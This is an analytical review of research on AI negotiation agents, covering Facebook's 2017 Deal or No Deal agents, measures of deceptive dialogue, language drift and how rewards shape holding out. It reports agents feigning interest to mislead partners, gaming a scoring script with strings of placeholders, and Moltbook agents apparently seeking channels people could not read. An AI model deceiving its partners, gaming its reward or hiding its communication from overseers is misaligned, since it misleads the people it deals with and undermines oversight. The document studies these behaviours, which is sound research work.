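Whether feigned interest counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) begins its review with the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false". Critics object that this covers honest mistakes. Some philosophers therefore require the deceiver to intend the false belief, while others also count omissions as deception, or letting someone keep a false belief they already hold.

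Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. They ask whether the system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human, and whether its training explains that behaviour. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title, takes its definition from studies of animal signalling, where researchers also can't ask the sender what it meant.

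The claim that Facebook's agents deceived their partners is easier to defend if deception does not require intent, but it still requires a systematic pattern of causing false beliefs. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the agents feigned interest, and they did not measure what partners believed. They show only that the agents produced messages that could have misled someone, in a game where misleading someone could be advantageous.

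*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires deception to be intentional, but defines intention by behaviour so that the definition can apply to a program. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and it does not believe the claim itself. In the paper's example, a war game, a defender knows whether it is strong or weak, but the attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. A weak defender may deter an attack by defending. To test whether it intended to, suppose the attacker will not attack whatever the defender does. A weak defender would then retreat, so it must have defended to prevent the attack.

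The test is harder to apply to the demand for the books. Suppose the person would have accepted the final deal whatever the agent had written first. An agent that asked for the books only to win concessions would then have no reason to ask for them, but it would have no reason to stop either, because every opening would lead to the same 10 points. In the war game, by contrast, a weak defender is better off retreating if nobody attacks. An experimenter could solve this problem by giving the agent a small penalty for requesting worthless items, then checking whether it requests them only when doing so can influence the partner. Lewis and colleagues ran no such test.

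### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to add the missing measurement of belief for language models. One model plays a speaker who may deceive, a second plays a listener who is not told to be suspicious, and a third grades the conversation. In the four tasks, a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents play Deal or No Deal.

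The study compares five measures. Three of them grade the speaker's messages: whether each one is deceptive, how deceptive it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether it contains false information. A fourth, deceptive regret, tracks how far the listener's beliefs move in any direction. The new measure, belief misalignment, tracks whether they move away from the truth:

M = [ d(φ, *bₙ*) − d(φ, *b*₀) ] / *n*

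φ is the list of true facts, *b*₀ is what the listener believes before the speaker's first message, and *bₙ* is what the listener believes after the speaker's last, the *n*th. The function d adds up the errors fact by fact, and a language model estimates the beliefs. For example, a buyer who starts out wrong about two facts and is right about everything after three messages gives (0 − 2) / 3, or −0.67. A positive number means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

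In a constructed example from the study, much like the feint with the books, two countries negotiate over a river. Country A, instructed to deceive, cares most about irrigation but claims that its priority is hydropower and that its farmers have switched to drought-resistant crops. It keeps its full irrigation volume. The grader's count of falsehoods was only 0.2, while belief misalignment was 0.72.

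To find out which measure agrees best with human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each task. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings (0.79), followed by deceptive regret (0.74), the yes-or-no label for deceptive messages (0.67) and the count of falsehoods (0.61). The sample is small, and the gap between the two belief-based measures is narrow.

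The formula compares only the first and last beliefs, so it detects feigned interest only if the person still overestimates the item's value at the end. Suppose a person first guesses that each book is worth 1 point to the agent, raises the guess to 2 after the opening demand, and returns to 1 when the agent gives the books away. Belief misalignment for the books would be zero, even though the false belief might have secured the deal.

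### Results on Deal or No Deal

Abdulhai and colleagues used a pool of three books, two hats and one ball, with each side's three values adding up to 10. They tested eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, first with only the game's instructions and then with an added instruction to lie, be honest or maximise points by any means. Agents reached agreement in 99.8% of the 3,372 dialogues. The table gives average belief misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1.

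| Model | No added instruction | Lie | Be honest | Maximise points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.19 | – | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
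| Mistral Instruct | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

For the seven models with complete results, the average is 0.31 without an added instruction and 0.43 with each of the three instructions, so telling the models to be honest had the same average effect as telling them to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when asked for honesty. It seems at least as likely that the measure, in this game, reflects something other than deception, such as how much the speaker talks about its preferences. The standard deviations, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, are also large compared with most of the differences.

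It is also unclear which score means that a listener's beliefs did not change, because the raw measure can be negative and Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 without explaining how. If they rescaled the full theoretical range linearly, no change would score 0.5, and all eight averages in the first column would mean that listeners ended up closer to the truth than they began.

The study's other measures gave different results for the same game. The grader labelled 39.5% of messages in Deal or No Deal as deceptive, the highest share among the four tasks, compared with about 26% overall. But belief misalignment was lower in this game than in any other. Both results could be right, since a negotiator can write many misleading messages without misleading anyone for long. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the low misalignment to most of the models playing poorly and giving literal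 answers.

Some of their conclusions about the game do not match their figures. They write that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, often makes models more deceptive here, but misalignment halved for the smaller Llama model and stayed the same for the larger one. They also write that an instruction to maximise points markedly reduces misalignment, but it rose for seven of the eight models. A separate table of differences shows the larger Llama assistant becoming less deceptive by 0.11 when told to lie, while the averages above show a rise of 0.10.

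In the last part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce deception in the smaller Llama model, rewarding it for keeping belief misalignment low over a whole conversation. The best version had a misalignment score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary assistant version of the model, but its task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model only to imitate a filtered set of dialogues lowered misalignment to 0.25 and left the task score almost unchanged at 0.52.

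All of this training used the house-viewing task, in which the speaker describes facts about a house. Nobody in the study trained a negotiator to stop misrepresenting its own preferences. Belief misalignment might also be the wrong reward for that purpose, since an agent could ask for worthless books and give them up before the end without penalty.

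## Drift away from human language

Language drift is the movement of an agent's messages away from human language while it trains for reward. Facebook's agents learned English from human dialogues before they practised for points, so their English could drift. When both partners trained at once, they wrote lines like "i can i i everything else". These lines became famous through press reports that falsely claimed Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm. Later researchers looked for ways to train a negotiator for points without making its English worse.

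### What counts as drift

An agent can change its strategy, and therefore what it chooses to say, without changing its English. If it stops accepting poor offers and starts asking for both hats, its messages will differ from those of the imitation model, but a person can still read them easily.

Drift also differs from inventing a code from nothing, because agents that start with meaningless symbols have no human language to drift from. OpenAI describes agents of this kind that, given large vocabularies, came to use a single utterance for a whole instruction, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". To discourage this, OpenAI rewarded the agents for choosing words already in frequent use. DeepMind's negotiators also began without a language. Facebook's garbled messages, by contrast, still contain recognisable pieces of English, such as "balls" and "everything else".

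The usual measure of drift is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts human text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*xₜ* | *x*₀ … *xₜ*₋₁, *g*) )

The sum runs over the *N* words of human dialogues that the model did not train on. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

Perplexity has two weaknesses as a measure of drift. It rises when an agent's strategy departs from what people do, even if its English is perfect. It can also miss a lot of nonsense, because it is computed on human messages rather than the agent's own. If a model that imitated people began writing gibberish in half its messages, it would give each human message about half the probability it did before. Spread over the 7.6 words of an average message, that drop would raise a perplexity of 5.47 only to about 6.0.

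### Why reward changes the wording

After each practice negotiation, the reward adjusts the probability of every word the agent wrote. Two wordings that lead to the same deal earn the same points, so the reward does not favor the grammatical one. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, said, "There was no reward to sticking to English language" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2017). He gave the example of an agent that writes "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

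Suppose agent A happens to write "ball ball me" and agent B responds by giving up two balls. If the deal earns both agents more points than usual, training makes A more likely to write those words again and B more likely to respond the same way. After enough repetitions, the phrase works as well between them as "I'd like two balls". Any code works if both agents share it, and English is only one of many. A person would not know the code, but no person takes part in the training.

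Drift can also happen without a second learner. Zhao and colleagues trained agents on a second task, in which an assistant gives travellers information on subjects such as trains and restaurants. The travellers' replies came from a fixed set of human conversations, and a script checked whether the agent had supplied the right information. An agent trained only for reward learned to string together placeholders for train numbers, places and days, because the script counted them. Its success rate rose from 61% to 79%, and its perplexity from 3.98 to 17.11.

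A simulated negotiator can have similar weaknesses. Yarats and Lewis warn that an agent may find uninterpretable strings of words that were absent from its partner's training and happen to earn points. Freezing the partner prevents the two agents from developing a shared code, but the learner can still exploit the partner's reactions to nonsense.

### Did Facebook's agents have a code?

Lewis and colleagues do not report how far or how often the agents drifted when both were trained. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* (2017) reproduces the best-known sample, which comes from an article in *The Atlantic*. In it, an agent called Alice keeps writing that balls "have zero" or "have a ball", followed by a long run of "to me". The other agent, Bob, keeps writing "everything else" with a varying number of "i"s. A Facebook spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that conversations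 like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) treats these messages as an efficient shorthand, in which Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" would mean that he takes three items and Alice gets the rest. That reading fits Batra's example of the repeated "the". But some of Alice's messages are long for a shorthand, at about twenty words, whereas human messages in the game average fewer than eight.

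The deals are also weak evidence that the agents had developed a code. The classifier that turned a finished conversation into a split would have produced one from any text, so two agents that began as copies of one network might sometimes record matching splits after an exchange that carried no information. To show that the messages had meaning, an experimenter would have to change Bob's valuations, see whether his messages changed in a regular way, and then see whether Alice responded to the change. Lewis and colleagues report no such test. The linguist who wrote the Language Log post was willing to call the system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language.

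### Two fixes and the remaining cost

Lewis and colleagues measured some movement away from human text even with Facebook's two remedies, the frozen partner and the regular imitation updates. As a second measure, they had each system rank 2,083 human-written messages at each point in the human test dialogues, and recorded how high it placed the message the person had actually sent.

| System | Perplexity on test dialogues | Average rank of the person's message |
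|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model | 5.47 | 521.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.86 | 517.6 |
| Rollouts | – | 844.1 |
| Both | – | 859.8 |

The small rise in perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86 means that the typical probability of a human word fell from about 18% to 17%. The ranking hardly changed, and if anything reinforcement learning brought it slightly closer to human choices.

The rollouts had a much larger effect on the ranking. A random order would put the person's message at about 1,042 on average, and an agent with rollouts placed it close to where chance would. Rollouts leave the network unchanged, and all the ranked messages were in human English, so the agent must have preferred different proposals. Lewis and colleagues caution that divergence on these measures may reflect strategic decisions about what to say, and they add that all four systems could hold a conversation with people.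 Few of the people appeared to realize that their partner was a machine.

Lewis and colleagues do not report what each fix achieved on its own. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, compared similar methods in a cooperative game. A speaker describes a picture, and a listener picks it out from ten. The agents first learned from human captions and then practised together for reward. After most rounds of practice, the listener became worse at understanding real English captions, but the next round of learning from human captions more than made up for the loss. Agents that practised without returning to the captions did much worse than those that alternated between the two.

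Freezing the speaker helped only slightly. Lowe and colleagues doubt that the ranking of the methods would hold in other settings, and their speaker and listener shared a goal, unlike negotiators. Still, the results suggest that Facebook's imitation updates protected the agent's English more than the frozen partner did.

Imitation can also come too late. In a simpler game about describing objects, Lowe and colleagues let agents invent a code before teaching them the target language. The agents corrected the words they were taught but kept their old meanings for the others, so two words could end up with the same meaning. Agents that started with the target language learned the remaining words through practice.

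### The story that Facebook pulled the plug

Facebook contributed to the story in its June 2017 announcement, where it wrote that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating" when both were updated. Early coverage, such as Inquirer Technology's *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017), repeated the phrase without claiming a shutdown.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) traces the news coverage that followed. On 14 July the website Co.Design printed an exchange between the agents Bob and Alice and reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. Later that month Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about the dangers of AI. Around 30 July, news sites began to report that Facebook had shut its system down because the agents had invented a language. An Indian news agency reported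 that the shutdown came a few days after the argument, although the paper published in June had already described freezing the partner agent and using imitation updates to keep the language close to human English.

Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted agents that could talk to people. When some experiments produced agents that did not use English words as people do, the researchers stopped those experiments and added other techniques. The story is therefore partly true, but Batra objected to calling this a shutdown. In a post quoted by Business Standard, he wrote that by that definition, every AI researcher has been "shutting down AI" whenever they stop a job on a machine.

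Some of the corrections introduced new errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) rightly dismissed the panic, but attributed the odd messages to a software bug that Facebook had found and fixed. According to the researchers, the program worked as written but included no incentive to use English. Ryan Lowe, who later led the experiments with pictures and captions, told The Register that drift away from ordinary language was a "very general phenomenon" among agents that train together.

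### Choosing a plan before the words

The 2017 network used the same parameters to choose a proposal and to word it, so rewarding a good proposal could also distort the wording. Yarats and Lewis separated the choice from the wording with 50 codes, each serving as a short-term plan for the next message.

The program learns the codes from the human dialogues. For each message, it tries all 50 codes and keeps the one that best predicts both the next message and the deal the players would reach if they stopped talking at that point. It then adjusts the network so that the chosen code predicts them better, and repeats the process. Because a code does not have to reproduce the message itself, the codes tend to group messages by their effect on the negotiation rather than by their wording.

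For a pool of two books, a hat and two balls, one code produced both "i need the books and the hat" and "i can give you the balls but i need the hat and books". When Yarats and Lewis left out the preliminary training, a single code could produce incompatible proposals, such as "i need both books and the hat" and "how about you get the hat and 1 ball".

With the codes settled, one part of the network learns to turn a code into words and another learns which code a person would choose. If *z* is the code, the probability of a message *x* is

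p(*x*) = Σ p(*x* | *z*, conversation) · p(*z* | values, pool, conversation)

where the sum runs over all the codes. The part that writes the words never sees the agent's values, which can affect a message only through the code. During reinforcement learning, Yarats and Lewis changed only the second factor. The reward could make the agent ask for the hat more often, but it could not change how the agent worded a request for a given code.

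In a test of the system on Mechanical Turk, people were paired at random with one of the models or with another person, for a total of 1,415 dialogues. They then rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Partner | Points scored | Language rating | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 | 3.07 |
| Plans, with reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 | 6.52 |
| Plans, with rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 | 4.89 |
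| Word by word, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 | 3.96 |
| Word by word, with reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 | 3.99 |
| Word by word, with rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 4.38 |
| Human | 6.64 | 3.85 | 6.36 |

The best system averaged 7.45 points, compared with 6.64 for people. But it used rollouts without reinforcement learning, so its score is weak evidence about the remedy for drift. The agent whose plans were trained for reward scored 6.26, below the human average.

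The language ratings also give only modest support for the remedy. After reinforcement learning, people rated the planning agent 3.60 and the word-by-word agent 3.52. The gap was larger before that training, at 3.68 against 3.56, so the planning agent's rating fell by 0.08 and the other's by 0.04. These differences are small, and Yarats and Lewis give no margins of error for them. Rollouts lowered both ratings by 0.13 without changing either network, which suggests that people marked the agents down partly for their bargaining.

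The tests between machines give clearer support. Reinforcement learning on the whole network achieved high rewards only with poor language, while training only the plans raised the reward and kept perplexity low. When Yarats and Lewis trained the whole network and interleaved imitation, as in 2017, an agent repeated the same message in 12% of dialogues, compared with 1% when they applied reward only to the plans.

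The new agent may have been no less stubborn, despite the fall to 1%. Its codes were designed to cover several wordings of one proposal, so it could make the same demand four times in different words, and a count of identical messages would not detect this.

### Rewarding hidden actions

Zhao and colleagues developed the idea further a year later. Their best agent for Deal or No Deal represents each message as ten hidden choices with twenty options each, which allows about ten trillion combinations instead of 50 codes. One part of the network makes the choices based on the conversation, and another part turns them into words. Both parts first learn from human dialogues. Only the part that makes the choices is then trained for reward, without any further imitation updates.

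The agent has to keep trying different actions to discover better ones, so Zhao and colleagues added a small penalty during imitation for settling too firmly on particular choices. The agent's best reward was 7.27 with the penalty and 4.23 without it, because the agent trained without it explored too little.

To compare systems, they drew a curve of reward against permitted perplexity. During training they saved copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and recorded the perplexity *pᵢ* and average reward *Rᵢ* of each one. The height of the curve at a perplexity limit *x* is

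*y*(*x*) = max *Rᵢ*, over all checkpoints with *pᵢ* < *x*

Suppose training produces these four checkpoints, with invented numbers:

| Checkpoint | Perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

The curve gives a reward of 3.9 at a perplexity limit of 6, 5.8 at a limit of 8, and 7.6 at a limit of 9. The third checkpoint never counts, because the second has both a higher reward and a lower perplexity. The curve rises early for a system that earns a high reward while still predicting human text well. It somewhat overstates every system's reward, because it picks the best checkpoint by reward in the test scenarios. Yarats and Lewis had already drawn a very similar plot in 2018.

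The agent with hidden actions had the better curves. The next table compares it with the word-by-word agent that exploited its practice partner with five messages. Each cell gives the results before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Perplexity | Points | Agreement rate | Different messages in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 5.23 → 8.23 | 3.75 → 7.61 | 59% → 86% | 109 → 5 |
| Hidden actions | 5.35 → 6.14 | 2.65 → 7.27 | 41% → 87% | 58 → 202 |

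The two trained agents earned similar rewards, but the word-by-word agent became much worse at predicting human text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it could raise its reward only by "deviating significantly from natural language". The five messages suggest another explanation for the worse predictions. An agent that has learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball will give a low probability to nearly everything else a person might write, so its perplexity will rise even if all five messages are flawless English. The experiment clearly shows that the agent's range of messages collapsed. Interleaved imitation did not prevent this, although the same method had held the rise in perplexity to 0.39 in Facebook's experiment.

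The smaller rise for the hidden actions, from 5.35 to 6.14, must come from the choice of actions, since the part that writes the words did not change. Keeping that part fixed does not guarantee good English, because it has only learned to handle combinations that came up during imitation. Zhao and colleagues also tried actions drawn from a continuous range of numbers, and training often broke down. They suspect that the search for reward led the agent to regions that imitation had never covered, where the wording was undefined.

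### Language models trained for reward

In early 2026, posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revived the story of the secret language. Some of the agents, which were built on large language models, appeared to want encrypted channels that people could not read. Kahn spoke to Batra about the parallel and argues that the cause was different. The Moltbook agents were no longer being trained, so no reward could be pulling their language away from English. They had learned from human text that includes science fiction and, as Batra noted, probably press coverage of his 2017 experiment. People had also staged or invented some of the most widely shared posts.

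This reasoning applies only to models that have stopped learning. Kahn adds that agents that learned mainly through reinforcement learning while cooperating with similar agents might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow.

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, though not every training recipe includes one. If *r* is the reward for a message *x*, the agent trains on

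*r* − β · log[ p_new(*x*) / p_original(*x*) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does much the same job as Facebook's imitation updates, but it holds the agent to the model it started from and needs no further human dialogues.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the trained model gives a certain message a probability of 0.2. If the original model gave it 0.05, the penalty is about 0.7 points. For a garbled message that the original model gave 0.001, the penalty is about 2.6 points, and the agent will keep using the message only if it gains more than that by doing so. But because the penalty depends only on the two probabilities, a shrewd counter-offer in perfect English receives the same penalty as the garbled message if the original model was equally unlikely to write it.

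## Holding out, giving way and failing to agree

Both players score zero when a negotiation in Deal or No Deal fails, so almost any deal is better than none. At least one possible deal always gives both players something, because Facebook's limits on the valuations guarantee that at least one type of item is valuable to both players and every other type is valuable to at least one of them. One player can take an item of the shared type while the other takes an item of a different type that they value. Even so, about one in five of the human pairs in Facebook's dataset failed to agree.

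### A gamble on what the other side wants

Hidden valuations can make it sensible to risk failing to agree. In the scenario with four books, two hats and one ball, suppose B makes a last offer that A can only accept or refuse. B values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. A values only the hats, at 5 each, but B can't see this. Twelve different lists of values for A fit what B knows. Suppose also that B treats all twelve as equally likely and that A accepts any offer worth at least one point.

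| B offers A | B keeps | A accepts under | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| one book | 9 points | 6 of 12 lists | 4.5 |
| the ball | 8 points | 9 of 12 lists | 6.0 |
| one book and the ball | 7 points | 11 of 12 lists | 6.4 |
| one hat and the ball | 6 points | all 12 lists | 6.0 |

The safe offer is a hat and the ball, but B does better on average by offering a book and the ball. (A book and a hat would do equally well.) The gamble fails only if A values nothing but hats, as is the case here. Both players then score zero, although the safe offer would have given A 5 points and B 6.

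A could try to prevent this by telling B that it only wants hats. But A could also gain from saying so when it isn't true. If A valued each book at 1 and each hat at 3, and B knew it, B would offer a single book, worth 1 point to A. By claiming to want only hats, A could get a hat, worth 3 points. B therefore has a reason to doubt the claim even when it is true.

The general argument runs as follows:

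1. Each player gains by seeming harder to satisfy than they really are.
2. Each player knows that the other has this motive, so neither can take the other's claims at face value.
3. Each asks for more than the safe amount, because the extra points outweigh a small risk of refusal.
4. Sometimes the guess is wrong, and the players lose a deal that would have helped them both.

Economists usually make this argument about a buyer and a seller haggling over one good. The seller gains by seeming to value the good more than she does, and the buyer by seeming to value it less than he does. According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, if either of them might value the good more than the other does, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every mutually profitable sale without an outside subsidy.

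Deal or No Deal differs from that setting in three ways. The buyer and the seller can't be sure that a profitable sale exists, whereas the players here can always both gain and are uncertain only about which deals would benefit them both. The players also have no money to even out a deal. And because each player's values add up to 10, a player who exaggerates the value of hats implies that the other items are worth less to them. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that talks must sometimes fail in this game, and the example with the last offer shows only that they can fail between players who make no mistakes.

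### Better deals, but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested their four systems with people on Mechanical Turk, using scenarios the systems had not trained on. An agent's score against people is its average points per completed deal multiplied by its agreement rate. Each pair of numbers below lists the agent first and the person second.

| System | Points per deal | Agreement rate | Score, failures as zero | Combined score |
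|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 76.5% | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 67.3% | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Rollouts | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 72.1% | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Both | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 57.2% | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 8.8 |

The agent that combined both methods was the only one to outscore its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2. But it scored no more than the likelihood model, which had only learned to imitate people and averaged 4.7. The combined agent's deals were worth 29% more to it, but it completed 25% fewer of them, which cancelled out the gain. Its partners scored 1.6 points less than people who faced the likelihood model. It outscored them because their scores fell more than its own did, and the two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

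Reinforcement learning alone made the agent's results worse, adding 0.2 points to its average deal but lowering its agreement rate by nine percentage points. Rollouts alone were the only method that raised its score, from 4.7 to 5.2. The agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points per deal, so it would have needed to reach agreement 65% of the time to match that score.

These figures do not fit well with one of the paper's main claims, that Lewis and colleagues are the first to show agents trained by reinforcement learning outperforming imitation-trained ones in negotiations with people. The claim holds for completed deals, but when failures count as zero, both agents with reinforcement learning scored below the imitation-trained agent. The gap between 4.6 and 4.7 is too small to mean much, though, and the paper gives no margins of error.

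Points per completed deal may also overstate how well the hardest bargainer does. Together, the agent and the person averaged 15.1 points in completed deals, about what Liao and colleagues calculated for players who always reach the largest joint reward. But nearly 18% of the agent's deals were not Pareto optimal, so it didn't always reach that reward. More likely, the completed deals came from easy talks, in which the two sides wanted different items and could agree despite the agent's demands. Talks in which they wanted the same items would have broken down and been left out of the average.

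Some pairs may have failed by finishing with conflicting records rather than by walking away. The agents' habit of writing "Deal" and then changing the terms could easily cause such conflicts. Lewis and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of failure, but they attribute the lower agreement rates largely to aggressive tactics.

### A practice partner that gave in

The same agents agreed far more often with the likelihood model, the partner they had practised against.

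| System | With the likelihood model | With people | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model | 87.9% | 76.5% | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 22.6 |
| Rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Both | 94.4% | 57.2% | 37.2 |

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts had the highest agreement rate against the likelihood model but the lowest with people. The difference lies in how the two kinds of partner responded to pressure, since valuations were equally hidden in every condition. According to Lewis and colleagues, the agents' repeated demands worked better on the likelihood model than on people. This agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the likelihood model.

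Some simple arithmetic shows why practice against such a partner teaches stubbornness. Suppose an agent can settle now for 5 points or keep demanding 10. After each demand, the partner gives in with probability *q*, leaves with probability *w*, and otherwise keeps talking. If the agent never backs down, its average score is

10 · *q* / (*q* + *w*)

If the partner almost never leaves, *w* is close to zero and the agent can expect nearly 10 points, however slowly the partner gives in. If a person gives in with probability *q* = 0.2 and leaves with probability *w* = 0.3, the agent can expect only 4 points and should have settled. These probabilities are invented. An agent trained against the likelihood model could learn only about that model's *q* and *w*. Rollouts have the same weakness, because the simulated partner comes from the same network.

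Rollouts alone did much less damage than rollouts combined with reinforcement learning, probably because the imitation network mostly proposed what people would write. After reinforcement learning, the candidate messages were already demanding, and the simulations then favoured those a compliant partner would accept.

The agents could still compromise. In one printed dialogue, the pool held three books, three hats and a ball, and both sides began by asking for the books and the hats. The person then offered to take only the books, and the agent accepted. The agent scored 7 and the person 6, the highest combined score any split could give. In the dialogue where an agent openly offered three worthless balls for a book and a hat, the person at first refused to give up the book, worth 3 points to them, but gave way when the agent repeated its demand.

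Lewis and colleagues write that people often preferred scoring zero to "capitulating to an uncompromising opponent". The people believed that their partner was another person, so they were not simply refusing to bargain with a machine. Pay may also have influenced them. If only the maximum score earned a bonus, as it did for the workers who produced the training data, a person facing a 3-point deal lost no money by leaving. People with more at stake might have left without a deal less often.

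### Language models that give way

Language models started with the opposite habit of giving way. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen language model, with 4 billion parameters, to act for a user in six kinds of negotiation, including Deal or No Deal. Before training, the model often opened with reasonable proposals but could give way completely after a rejection. In one game, hats and balls were worth 5 points each to the model and books were worth nothing. After some resistance, it accepted a single book and scored zero.

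Hua and colleagues attribute this to assistant training, which rewards models for being agreeable, open and eager to reach consensus. That is plausible, but it can't explain why, in other games, the same untrained model repeated nearly the same proposal until its partner walked away, as Facebook's agents did. Both habits could come from not having learned how to respond to a refusal. Explicit rejections made up at most 3% of the untrained models' actions across the games studied.

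Language models can also fail to agree because they lose track of who gets which items. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a study from Meta, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model bargained over three books, a hat and two balls. The first copy valued each book and ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. The second valued the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Both said which items they liked best, and the first also said that the hat was worthless to it. The second then proposed a split but confused its own share with its partner's. Although they had exchanged all the information they needed, they spent the remaining turns repeating calculations and never reached a deal.

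Untrained models drifted from their assigned values in long conversations often enough that the researchers had the program restate the model's own values and the contents of the pool before every message. A model that loses track of its values can give away something valuable by mistake. With the reminder, the study measures how well a model bargains when it doesn't have to remember its values. Facebook's 2017 task was no harder in this respect, because its network also received its values at every step.

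Predicting what the partner will do next seems to matter more than knowing what the partner wants. Hua and colleagues' untrained model inferred the partner's preferences correctly about 62% of the time and predicted the partner's next action correctly about 54% of the time. Among their trained models, those that predicted actions better also negotiated better, but accuracy about preferences had little relationship with the results. This fits the failures against people in 2017, when the agents needed to predict whether one more demand would make a person leave. However, the link between predicting actions and negotiating well is only a correlation. Training on demonstrations that included predictions of this kind about the partner raised the score in Deal or No Deal by just 0.016, from 0.580 to 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1.

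### How the reward changes the price of failure

Developers can make a model hold out more or less by changing how they score a deal. Hua and colleagues bent the scale so that good deals count for much more than mediocre ones. If *z* is the share of its maximum 10 points that a player earns, the reward is

*r* = [ σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2) ] / [ σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2) ]

σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The reward climbs fastest around *m*, a reference score for each player in each scenario. To find *m*, the program lists the Pareto optimal deals in which neither player would rather have the other's share, and takes the player's best score among them.

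In the scenario with the books and hats, *m* is 1 for A, because A can take both hats and leave B content with the books and the ball. For B, *m* is 0.8. The rewards are as follows.

| Deal | A's points | A's reward | B's points | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes both hats | 10 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.35 |
| A takes one hat | 5 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.68 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This changes how much risk is worth taking. With plain points, A should refuse one hat and hold out for two only if it has at least an even chance of getting them. On the bent scale, a 14% chance is enough. For B, the chance needed to hold out for 8 points instead of taking 6 falls from 75% to 52%. A model trained this way has a strong incentive to hold out after a rejection, and some incentive to let more talks fail.

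*Iterative Policy Optimization* penalises delay instead. The reward is the number of points divided by 5, and it shrinks by 10% with each further turn. A deal for 8 points earns 1.30 in the third turn but 0.94 in the sixth. A 6-point deal in the third turn earns 0.97, so holding out three more turns for two extra points slightly lowers the reward. Facebook's 2017 discount factor did not penalise delay, because it left the value of a late deal unchanged.

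Both trained models gave way less easily without failing to agree more often. Hua and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the model. Their model's score in Deal or No Deal rose from 0.583 to 0.656, within the 0.653 to 0.671 range of four much larger OpenAI models. After training, about 14% of the model's actions were rejections, usually with a counter-offer or a reason. Its messages became more polite, and the rate of terms such as "firm" and "final offer" stayed at 2%.

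Only 0.5% of the model's games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5% for a version trained by imitation. Hua and colleagues don't report the no-deal rate for the untrained model. Games with zero reward fell from 4.7% for the imitation-trained version to 2.5%. If these include every failed negotiation, then deals that gave the agent nothing rose from about 0.2% of games to 2%, so the model still sometimes gave in.

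The same training had a much larger effect on price haggling, raising the score in one game from 0.17 to 0.84. But a model trained to haggle did slightly worse than the untrained model at dividing books, hats and balls. Setting an extreme opening price and conceding slowly is useful when there is only one issue to negotiate, but it doesn't help a player find out which items to trade.

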